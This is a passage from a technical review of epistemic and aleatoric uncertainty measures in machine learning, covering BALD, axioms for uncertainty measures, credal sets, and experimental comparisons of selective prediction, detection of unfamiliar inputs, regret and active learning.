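Bickford Smith and colleagues note that this creates a puzzle about BALD, the rule that requests labels where mutual information is highest. If BALD worked by predicting the long-run fall in entropy, then requesting labels where total entropy is highest should work better than BALD in settings where total entropy predicts that fall more accurately than mutual information does. In their active-learning experiments, BALD still outperformed entropy in those settings.

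They explain this by the short horizon of active learning. The learner updates and chooses again after each label, so what matters is how much the next label will reveal about the parameters. In their two simple models, mutual information estimates this more accurately than it estimates the long-run fall, though they don't claim that the pattern holds everywhere. Their explanation also depends on the size of the errors, while choosing labels depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. A score can be far from the long-run fall at every input and still rank the inputs well.

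Information about the parameters does not always improve predictions, and Bickford Smith and colleagues report that scores aimed at the predictions of interest can work better than BALD. Paplhám and colleagues make a related point about regret, which measures the current model's error at one input. Even the true regret is not the right score for choosing which inputs to label, because a label is valuable if it improves the retrained model across all the inputs that matter. Labelling a very unusual photograph, for example, may remove a large regret there and improve almost nothing else.

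### The axioms of Wimmer and colleagues

Wimmer and colleagues also object to the terms themselves, even when the learner's posterior is exact. They list six properties, A0 to A5, that they think uncertainty measures should have, and check whether the entropy-based terms have them. All six concern the learner's belief about the label probabilities, which for two labels is a distribution over the probability of "cat".

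Sale, Hofman and colleagues, in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, check two families of measures against the same list. The first family computes the entropy terms for each label against all the others, then adds them up over the labels. With two labels, these sums are exactly twice the ordinary terms, so the results carry over. The second family uses variances instead of entropies.

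| Axiom | Requirement | Entropy terms | Variance terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | No term is negative | Yes | Yes |
| A1 | The epistemic term is zero only if the belief is certain of one prediction | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | The epistemic term and the total are highest for the uniform belief | Total only | Total only |
| A3 | Spreading out a belief around the same mean raises the epistemic term | Yes | Yes |
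| A4 | Moving a belief towards even odds, with its spread unchanged, raises the aleatoric term and the total | Total only | Yes |
| A5 | Moving a belief with its spread unchanged leaves the epistemic term unchanged | No | Yes |

The table gives A3 for the epistemic term only, but Wimmer and colleagues also want the total to rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean. The entropy of the averaged prediction doesn't rise in that case, because it depends only on the mean.

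Their main examples, in bits, are these:

- The uniform belief has an epistemic term of 0.28 and an aleatoric term of 0.72 (0.193 and 0.500 nats), although people commonly use it to represent knowing nothing.
- A belief that gives equal weight to certainty of "cat" and certainty of "dog" has an epistemic term of 1.00, the maximum. Wimmer and colleagues think that this learner knows more than the uniform one, because it has ruled out everything in between.
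- Two uniform beliefs of the same width, from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85, have epistemic terms of 0.04 and 0.08.

The last value is too high. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* gives epistemic terms of 0.027 and 0.030 nats (0.039 and 0.043 bits) for the two beliefs, and a direct calculation confirms them. The terms still violate A5, but they differ by about a tenth, not by a factor of two. Moving the belief to the edge has a larger effect, raising the term to 0.047 nats for the belief from 0.6 to 1.

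Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information violates A3, but this contradicts the result of Sale and colleagues. Their example compares even weights on 0.45 and 0.95 with the uniform belief, and A3 does not apply because the means differ (0.7 and 0.5). Because p ln p is strictly convex, spreading a belief out around the same mean lowers the average entropy of its predictions. The entropy of the mixture stays the same, so the epistemic term rises.

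No measure can satisfy both A2 and the strict form of A3. Splitting each probability p in the uniform belief into certainty of "cat" with weight p and certainty of "dog" with weight 1 − p spreads the belief out without changing its mean. The resulting belief puts half its weight on each of two opposed certainties. Strict A3 requires this belief to have a higher epistemic term than the uniform belief, while A2 requires the uniform belief to have the highest term of all. Objecting that opposed certainties score too high therefore means choosing A2 over strict A3. Variance also scores opposed certainties above the uniform belief, and Toure and Stephens find that none of the three epistemic measures they compare is highest for the uniform belief. Sale and colleagues, who include Wimmer, acknowledge that A2 is controversial.

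Wimmer and colleagues also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic uncertainty and noise. They argue that before a learner has seen any data, its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are on the same scale, the difference between them is then zero, even though the real noise may be positive. They conclude that the difference can at best be a lower bound on the real noise, and that ideal measures of epistemic uncertainty and noise may not sum to the total.

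### Regret and ignorance

The values in these examples are all correct as expected log-loss regrets. A learner who is certain that the label is settled but does not know which one it is announces 0.5 and expects a loss of 0.693. Learning the right model would eliminate all of that loss. Under the uniform belief, she also announces 0.5 and expects a loss of 0.693, but she would still expect to lose 0.500 after learning the coin's probability, so learning it would reduce her expected loss by only 0.193. In the A5 example, a belief near the edge has more regret than an equally wide belief in the middle because an error of a given size in a probability raises log loss more when the probability is near 0 or 1.

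*Subjective Risk Decomposition* therefore treats the axioms as constraints on modelling choices, not as requirements for every measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) likewise defines epistemic uncertainty as the expected reduction in loss from learning the true distribution, which gives the entropy-based terms under log loss. This definition also answers the objection to adding the terms. The aleatoric and epistemic terms sum exactly to total uncertainty because total uncertainty and the aleatoric term are both expected losses under the same belief, whether or not the aleatoric term equals the real noise.

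Wimmer and colleagues accept that the mathematics is correct, but conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the plausible predictions, whereas many people use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean ignorance. The reply concedes this point. A low epistemic term is not evidence that the model has learned much, because even a uniform belief has a term of only 0.193.

The disagreement arises partly because the measure counts only one forecast. Suppose the forecaster predicts a series of flips and updates her belief after each one. By the chain rule, her total expected regret is the mutual information between the coin's probability and the whole series. With two opposed certainties, the first flip reveals which is right, so the total is 0.693 for a series of any length. Under the uniform belief, it is 0.193 for one flip, 0.330 for two and 0.854 for ten. It passes 0.693 at the seventh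 flip and grows without limit. Someone who must make many forecasts about the same coin is therefore worse off with the uniform belief, which matches the intuition behind A2. For a series of seven or more flips, the measure violates A3 instead.

This defence covers only the definition of the terms. The aleatoric term can still be far from the real noise, as the ensembles trained on 500 photographs show. The defence also doesn't help when the posterior is wrong, because the expected regret is then an average over the wrong possibilities.

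### Variances and sets of predictions

The variance measures of Sale and colleagues treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. For label k, the total is the variance of the outcome, the aleatoric part is the average of p_θ(k)(1 − p_θ(k)), and the epistemic part is the variance of p_θ(k). Summing each over the labels gives the corresponding term under Brier loss.

Changing to variance therefore means changing from log loss to Brier loss. The epistemic term then meets A5 because Brier loss penalises an error of a given size equally at every probability, but this is a disadvantage when forecasting rare disasters. Sale and colleagues found that the variance and entropy measures performed similarly in tests of abstention and of detecting unfamiliar images.

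A learner can also represent its belief as a credal set, which is a set of plausible predictions with no weights on them. Hofman and colleagues call such a learner a Levi agent, after the philosopher Isaac Levi, and give two reasons for leaving the predictions unweighted. First, a uniform distribution over two labels can mean either that the learner knows the odds are even or that it knows nothing. Second, a uniform distribution over a network's parameters does not generally give a uniform distribution over its predictions, so a learner that uses one to express ignorance about the parameters will seem to know something about the label.

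In the three-model example, the set could contain every cat probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The total uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set, 0.693. In one proposal, the aleatoric part is the lowest entropy, 0.325, and the epistemic part is the difference, 0.368. In another, the epistemic part is the generalized Hartley measure, which for two labels is the width of the range times ln 2. Here that is 0.8 × 0.693 = 0.555, which leaves 0.139 as the aleatoric part. The next table applies these measures to the beliefs that Wimmer and colleagues discuss, with the full range from the lowest to the highest probability as the set in each case.

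| Belief about the probability of "cat" | Mutual information | Label-wise variance | Highest minus lowest entropy | Generalized Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.193 | 0.167 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Certain of "cat" or certain of "dog" | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.082 | 0.277 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.270 | 0.277 |

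Both credal measures are highest under complete ignorance, where all the uncertainty counts as epistemic, as Wimmer and colleagues think it should. But they give the same value to two opposed certainties, which span the same range of probabilities. The difference between entropies also depends much more on location than mutual information does. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) reports that the generalized Hartley measure satisfies all six of the paper's axioms for credal sets, and that the difference between entropies fails one. Hofman and colleagues still see no fully satisfactory way to split total uncertainty for credal sets, because a part obtained by subtraction violates most of the desirable properties.

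Without weights, the learner can't calculate an expected regret and can only limit its largest possible regret. Under complete ignorance about two labels, announcing 0.5 gives the lowest limit, 0.693. The range of predictions also depends only on the ensemble's most extreme members. An ensemble of 100 models in which 99 predict 0.5 and one predicts 0.99 has the same range as an ensemble split evenly between the two predictions, although their epistemic terms are 0.006 and 0.193.

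A newer proposal, *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, keeps the weights but measures how spread out the most plausible values are. Its measures satisfy a restated version of A0 to A5, with A4 only in its weak form. The restated A2 requires only that a flatter, more spread-out belief have more uncertainty, and no longer singles out the uniform belief.

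## How the measures perform in experiments

If the epistemic term is an expected regret, the natural test is to compare it with a model's actual regret. Computing that regret requires the true label distribution at each input, but most datasets have only one label per input. Researchers have therefore judged uncertainty measures mainly by how useful they are for rejecting likely errors, detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing examples to label. Different measures often do best on different tests, because each test has a different ideal score.

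### Four tests and their ideal scores

In each test, a score ranks the inputs and the system acts on those with the highest scores. Paplhám and colleagues derive the ideal score for each test. In the table, p* is the true label distribution at an input and q is the deployed prediction.

| Test | Action on inputs with high scores | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Decline to answer, to keep the average loss low | Real expected loss, which is H(p*) + KL(p*‖q) under log loss |
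| Ranking by regret | Decline to answer, to keep the average regret low | Real regret, which is KL(p*‖q) under log loss |
| Spotting unfamiliar data | Flag the input | Probability of the input under the unfamiliar source, divided by its probability under the familiar one |
| Active learning | Ask for a label and retrain | Expected fall in the average loss over all test inputs |

Selective prediction and regret can conflict over which input to reject first. For example, people split evenly on whether an ambiguous photograph shows a cat, and the model also predicts 0.5, so its expected loss is 0.693 and its regret is zero. A clear photograph certainly shows a cat, but the model predicts only 0.55, so its loss and regret are both 0.598. Selective prediction should reject the ambiguous photograph first, while a system judged on regret should reject the clear one.

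The ideal score for spotting unfamiliar data is the ratio of an input's frequency in the unfamiliar data to its frequency in the familiar data. If night-time photographs make up 1 per cent of the familiar data and 40 per cent of the unfamiliar data, the ideal score for a typical night-time photograph is 40, even if the model classifies such photographs perfectly. More training data would shrink the epistemic term for these photographs but would not change their ideal score.

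In active learning, nobody can compute the ideal score for a neural network, because it requires p* and a retrained model for every candidate input and every label it might receive. If the goal is to learn about the parameters instead of reducing the loss, the ideal score for one label is the mutual information, which the BALD rule uses. This score is no longer ideal when the learner requests several labels at once, because picking the inputs with the highest separate scores ignores the overlap in what their labels reveal. In the three-model example, one label for the photograph carries 0.289 nats about the models, but two independent labels for it carry 0.435 nats, not 0.579.

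Paplhám and colleagues compared the ideal scores on a regression problem where they knew the true function, the noise and the density of the training data. They fitted a Bayesian model that could represent the true function exactly, then marked the 20 per cent of inputs that each ideal score ranks highest. The sets for selective prediction and regret shared about 41 per cent of their inputs. The set for selective prediction shared at most 2 per cent with the sets for unfamiliar data and for labelling, and no other pair shared more than about 52 per cent. Some of the difference between mutual information and regret arises because the experiment measured regret by squared error rather than log loss.

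### Rejecting likely errors

Schweighofer and colleagues tested the nine measures of their framework with ensembles of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs with 10 and 100 labels), SVHN (digits from house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet. In the selective-prediction test, they varied the share of rejected test images from zero to half and averaged the accuracy on the rest. The next table gives this average over the four datasets, in per cent, for a single network's predictions and for the mixture's.

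| Score used to reject images | Single network predicts | Mixture predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 88.12 | 90.23 |
| Average entropy | 87.95 | 90.11 |
| Mutual information | 88.12 | 90.07 |
| Average KL divergence of the single network from every member | 88.23 | 89.17 |
| Baseline | 79.67 | 83.02 |

Every measure in the table raises the accuracy by at least six points, and the choice between total uncertainty and mutual information changes it by 0.16 points or less. Total uncertainty does slightly better when the mixture predicts, as the proof by Hofman and colleagues would suggest. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend matching the measure to whichever model predicts. The evidence for this is stronger when the mixture predicts, because the measure built around the single network then loses about a point. When the single network predicts, that measure's advantage over total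 uncertainty is 0.11 points, about the standard deviation between runs.

A simpler score may be enough for this task. In the *probly* benchmark, which used a larger network on ImageNet, a single network was highly competitive, and only some of the more elaborate methods beat it.

### Spotting unfamiliar images

Schweighofer and colleagues found that total uncertainty and the aleatoric measures were better on average than the epistemic ones at spotting unfamiliar images. Many researchers expect the epistemic term to do best at this task, because a model should know least about data unlike anything it was trained on. The experiments mixed the test images of one dataset with those of another and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. An epistemic measure was best in only one of the 16 pairings,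 Tiny-ImageNet against SVHN.

They suggest that the datasets may contain little label noise. Total uncertainty is high for both ambiguous and unfamiliar images, but this rarely matters if almost every familiar image is clear. Total uncertainty then has an advantage, because it rises when all the ensemble's members make similarly vague predictions for an unfamiliar image, and mutual information does not.

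Schweighofer and colleagues tested how well the measures separate clean CIFAR-10 test images from corrupted versions, with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The epistemic measures detected the corruption better than the others at intermediate levels, and all the measures did about equally well at the highest level.

This advantage may not carry over to other datasets. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh trained eighteen uncertainty methods on ImageNet and tested them on images corrupted at the second of five levels. Among the methods that produce a spread of predictions, the best was a shallow ensemble, a single network with several output layers. When they measured its uncertainty with mutual information instead of the measure that worked best for it, it did no better than an ordinary network.

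In the *probly* benchmark, deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting images very different from ImageNet's. The benchmark scored the methods by epistemic uncertainty, so this result supports using an ensemble but does not show that mutual information detects such images better than the entropy of the same ensemble's averaged prediction.

### Comparing scores with real regret

Measuring regret requires several labels for every test input. Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels per image, and treated the label frequencies as p*. They also used eight smaller image datasets from the DCIC collection, which covers subjects such as plankton and tree species. Their last dataset was APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with several people's guesses of each person's age. They compared fourteen uncertainty methods, training each with three random seeds,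 or five for APPA-REAL.

The regret test accepts inputs in order of increasing uncertainty, computes the average regret of the accepted inputs after each acceptance, and averages these values. The result is then rescaled so that 0 is the ideal order and 1 is a random order. Suppose three images have real regrets of 0, 0.1 and 0.8. Accepting them in that order gives average regrets of 0, 0.05 and 0.3, which average 0.117, whereas a random order averages 0.3. If an uncertainty score places the worst image before the middle one, the average regrets are 0, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.233. The rescaled result is (0.233 − 0.117)/(0.3 − 0.117) = 0.64, so misplacing a single input with a large regret can make the result much worse.

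The fifty labels per image are a sample, so the measured regret is slightly too high on average. With two classes, the excess is about 1/(2 × 50) = 0.01 nats, by the same approximation that gave the epistemic term after n observations. With five labels per image, it would be roughly 0.1 nats, which could hide real differences between inputs.

Paplhám and colleagues ranked the fourteen methods on each test, using each method's epistemic estimate as its score, and compared the rankings. In the next table, a rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The DCIC column gives the median without three datasets on which the ranking by regret was unstable.

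| Test compared with the ranking by regret | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting similar but unfamiliar images (near) | 0.18 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Spotting very different images (far) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| The regret test with another seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The last row shows that the regret ranking is fairly stable, so random variation between training runs does not explain the low values. But with only fourteen methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to differ from zero at the 5 per cent level, so the value of 0.18 is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. The results also depend on the loss. When Paplhám and colleagues measured regret on CIFAR-10H with Brier or 0/1 loss, the correlations between the regret ranking and the rankings for unfamiliar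 data were between 0.22 and 0.53.

The next table shows the ranks of five of the methods on CIFAR-10H, where 1 is the best of fourteen. DDU fits a density to a network's internal features and treats inputs in sparse regions as uncertain. The evidential network is a Dirichlet network. The last column uses the average regret without rescaling, so it depends on the size of the regrets as well as their order.

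| Method | Near unfamiliar data | Far unfamiliar data | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret, order only | Regret, order and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| DDU | 2 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| SWAG | 11 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The evidential network is best at ordering inputs by regret but has the highest regret overall. This may explain why *probly* reports that evidential methods do worse than a single network at selective prediction on ImageNet. That benchmark measures accuracy on the accepted images, so ordering the inputs well cannot make up for inaccurate predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues found the same trade-off, with evidential methods unusually good at telling right answers from wrong ones but losing this advantage when methods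 were compared at similar accuracy.

The most relevant comparison for choosing between the terms of the identity is between different scores of the same method. The next table gives the rescaled regret on CIFAR-10H under log loss, where lower is better.

| Method | Epistemic term | Aleatoric term | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.246 | 0.217 | 0.216 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.476 | 0.466 | 0.466 |
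| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Dropout (rate 0.1) | 0.540 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

The epistemic term is meant to estimate regret, but total uncertainty ranked the images by regret slightly better. The epistemic estimate tied with total uncertainty for two of the fourteen methods and did worse for the other twelve.

This does not contradict the identity, which equates mutual information with the average regret under the model's own posterior. But it means these approximate posteriors add no useful information about which images have the most regret. The dataset also favours total uncertainty. The networks learned from one label per image, and regret made up 69 per cent of their real expected loss. Real loss and real regret ranked the images almost identically (rank correlation 0.99), so a score that ranks images well by one also ranks them well by the other.

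When networks learn from the annotators' label frequencies, they have less regret, and selective prediction and regret rank the methods differently. On one of the tree datasets, regret was then only 23 per cent of the expected loss, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.25. Few existing datasets have this property.

### Why the two estimates rise and fall together

Mucsányi and colleagues' 2024 benchmark tested whether the aleatoric and epistemic terms measure different things. Twelve of its nineteen methods produce a spread of predictions, so the identity applies to them. The rank correlation between the two terms was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the decomposition fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

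They considered whether the correlation might be real, since ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet and a model should therefore know less about them. To estimate how much correlation was unavoidable, they compared the entropy of human labels with the models' epistemic uncertainty and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that an ordinary network's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15 with a measure of how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. They therefore attributed the much higher correlations to a fault in the decomposition.

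Paplhám and colleagues measured the real quantities and reached a different conclusion. The entropy of the human labels and the networks' real regret had a rank correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H. Perfect estimates of the two would be just as correlated, so a high correlation alone does not show that the estimates have failed.

Training on one label per image probably explains much of this. A network trained this way tends to be confident even when people disagree. If it predicts "cat" with probability 0.99, its regret is 0.010 on a photograph that certainly shows a cat and 1.614 on one where people split evenly. The ambiguous photograph therefore has both more noise and more regret. Consistent with this explanation, training on the annotators' label frequencies lowered the real correlation on all eight DCIC datasets, to between −0.16 and 0.62.

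The identity also contributes to the correlation between the estimates. Neither term can exceed the total, so both are small whenever the mixture is confident, as it is for most test images. Schweighofer and colleagues found that their measures formed highly correlated groups on CIFAR-10 test images but were only weakly correlated on images from an unfamiliar dataset.

The correlation between a method's two estimates is also a poor guide to their quality. On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network's estimates had a correlation of 0.999, and it was the best method at ordering images by regret. The only method with a negative correlation, −0.625, was the worst. Neither method uses mutual information as its epistemic estimate, but for any pair of estimates, a benchmark that rewards low correlation may reward bad ones.

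### The Pareto gap

Paplhám and colleagues propose a direct test of whether having two estimates is useful. Suppose a hospital wants its system to answer as many scans as possible while keeping both the average loss and the average regret of the answers within limits. Each answered scan uses up part of both allowances. If ν is the price of a unit of loss and η the price of a unit of regret, the system should answer a scan when

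ν(A* + E*) + ηE* ≤ a fixed threshold

where A* is the real noise, H(p*), and E* is the real regret. Regret appears twice because it is also part of the loss. Collecting terms and rescaling the weights to add up to one gives the ideal score

(1 − λ)A* + λE*, with λ between 1/2 and 1

λ is 1/2 when only the loss matters, so the score ranks inputs by total loss, and λ is 1 when only the regret matters. The ambiguous photograph has A* = 0.693 and the clear one has E* = 0.598, so the clear photograph is rejected first once λ exceeds 0.537, which is only slightly above 1/2.

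A method that estimates A* and E* well could solve all of these problems by changing the weights on its two estimates. The Pareto gap measures how far a method falls short of this. For each ideal trade-off between the share of inputs answered, the average loss and the average regret, it takes the distance to the nearest trade-off the method can reach, counting only the quantities on which the method is worse. It then averages these distances. The gap is 0 for a method that reaches every ideal trade-off and 1 for a method that orders inputs at random.

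On CIFAR-10H, using both uncertainty estimates gave almost no benefit over using a single score. For a deep ensemble, the best weighted sum of the two estimates had a gap of 0.262, compared with 0.269 for the best single score. For the median method, using both estimates reduced the gap by 6 per cent. Even that overstates the benefit, because the experimenters chose the weights on the test images.

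CIFAR-10H is an undemanding test, however, because loss and regret rank its images in nearly the same order, so a single perfect score would be close to ideal for every λ. Two of the DCIC datasets are more informative because the rank correlation between their real loss and regret is only about 0.5. The median gap on these was 0.40 and 0.28, and using both estimates reduced it by 4 and 9 per cent respectively. Separate estimates could help on these datasets, but those from current methods mostly do not.

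### Choosing images to label

Houlsby and colleagues designed BALD for active learning, where its record against total uncertainty is mixed. Schweighofer and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST) with ensembles of five small networks. They began with 20 labelled images and added the five highest-scoring images in each round. Mutual information was the best epistemic measure, but total uncertainty did equally well. Reverse mutual information and the pairwise divergence did worst overall. Until the training set reached about 100 labels, choosing images at random beat every measure, perhaps because networks trained on so few images disagree in uninformative ways.

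The experiment on FashionMNIST, a harder set of clothing images, began with 1,000 labels and added 15 per round. Total uncertainty and average entropy both beat mutual information, and after about 1,500 labels even random choice did slightly better than the epistemic measures. By contrast, BALD outperformed entropy in the experiments of Bickford Smith and colleagues. BALD's justification covers only one label at a time, so choosing 15 images at once without allowing for overlap puts it at a disadvantage, but the same is true of the other scores.

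Paplhám and colleagues found little difference between mutual information and total uncertainty for choosing which CIFAR-10 images to label. They added 1,000 labels in each of nine rounds and averaged the test accuracy over the rounds. With a dropout rate of 0.1, average accuracy was 78.6 per cent with mutual information, 78.7 with total uncertainty and 77.6 with random choice.

To test whether poor estimates of regret explain such results, Paplhám and colleagues gave the learner the real regret of its current model, computed from the repeated labels. They used seven DCIC datasets, in most cases starting with 500 labelled images and adding 500 in each of eight rounds. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained on one label per image.

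| Dataset | Random, average over rounds | Real regret, average over rounds | Random, final round | Real regret, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthic | 65.3 | 60.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| MiceBone | 77.1 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 80.4 |
| Pig | 51.0 | 47.7 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Plankton | 87.2 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 89.9 |
| Treeversity#1 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| Treeversity#6 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Turkey | 81.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 85.5 |

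Averaged over the rounds, choosing by real regret did worse than random choice on six of the seven datasets. With networks trained on the annotators' label frequencies, it stayed within 3 per cent of random choice. Across both settings, ordinary scores from the same network, such as its entropy, beat real regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

By the final round, regret had overtaken random choice on five of the seven datasets, so much of its poor average comes from the early rounds. It is still a bad choice for a learner with a small labelling budget, but the table does not show that the labels it chooses are useless.

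The failure fits Paplhám and colleagues' point that a large regret at one input does not mean that labeling it will improve the retrained model on other inputs. Ambiguous images are another problem when each gets only one label. A confident network has a large regret on an image that people label differently, but training on a single label makes the network confident again and does not correct the error. In support of this explanation, choosing images by the entropy of their human labels did worse than choosing by regret on all seven datasets.

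On APPA-REAL, where the task is to estimate a person's age, choosing by regret gave a lower test error than random choice for all fourteen methods when the networks were trained on the annotators' label frequencies. But ten of the methods had an even lower error with one of their own scores.

Active learning was also a weak test of the uncertainty estimates themselves. Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing which examples to label, using the same type of network on CIFAR-10. Under log loss, methods with higher average accuracy tended to produce retrained networks with lower regret (rank correlation 0.76), but accuracy was only weakly correlated with how well the networks' epistemic estimates ranked that regret (0.17). A method can therefore do well in active learning because its networks predict well, even if its uncertainty estimates are poor.

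### Errors that every member shares

All of these scores depend on disagreement or vagueness among the models, so they can't detect an error that every model makes with confidence. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman) studied shared errors in a regression problem with a known answer. The true function oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left of the input range, and is simple with large noise on the right. The experiment used a deep ensemble whose members each predict a mean and a noise variance.

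The networks failed to learn the oscillations on the left. Each network's fitted noise variance included its own squared error, so the ensemble's aleatoric estimate was too high there. Its epistemic estimate stayed low because the networks made similar predictions.

The experiment split the variance of the prediction, not its entropy, but the same errors affect mutual information. Suppose the true noise variance at an input is 0.01, every network's mean is about 0.3 too high, and the means vary between networks with a variance of 0.001. The networks learn a noise variance of about 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10. The Gaussian formula gives a mutual information of ½ ln(1 + 0.001/0.10) = 0.005, while the averaged prediction's actual regret under log loss is 1.151. The shared error goes undetected and also lowers the estimate, which would have been 0.048 with the same disagreement and the correct noise variance.

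Jiménez and colleagues conclude that no method based on a spread of predictions can fully estimate epistemic uncertainty, because none has access to the truth needed to reveal the shared error. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that a model using such a method can still be trusted locally if it is epistemically calibrated, and states a theorem that a calibrated model's spread cannot include bias. Ordinary ensemble training does not guarantee this calibration, so the argument does not make the ensemble's low estimate in the oscillating region any safer to use.
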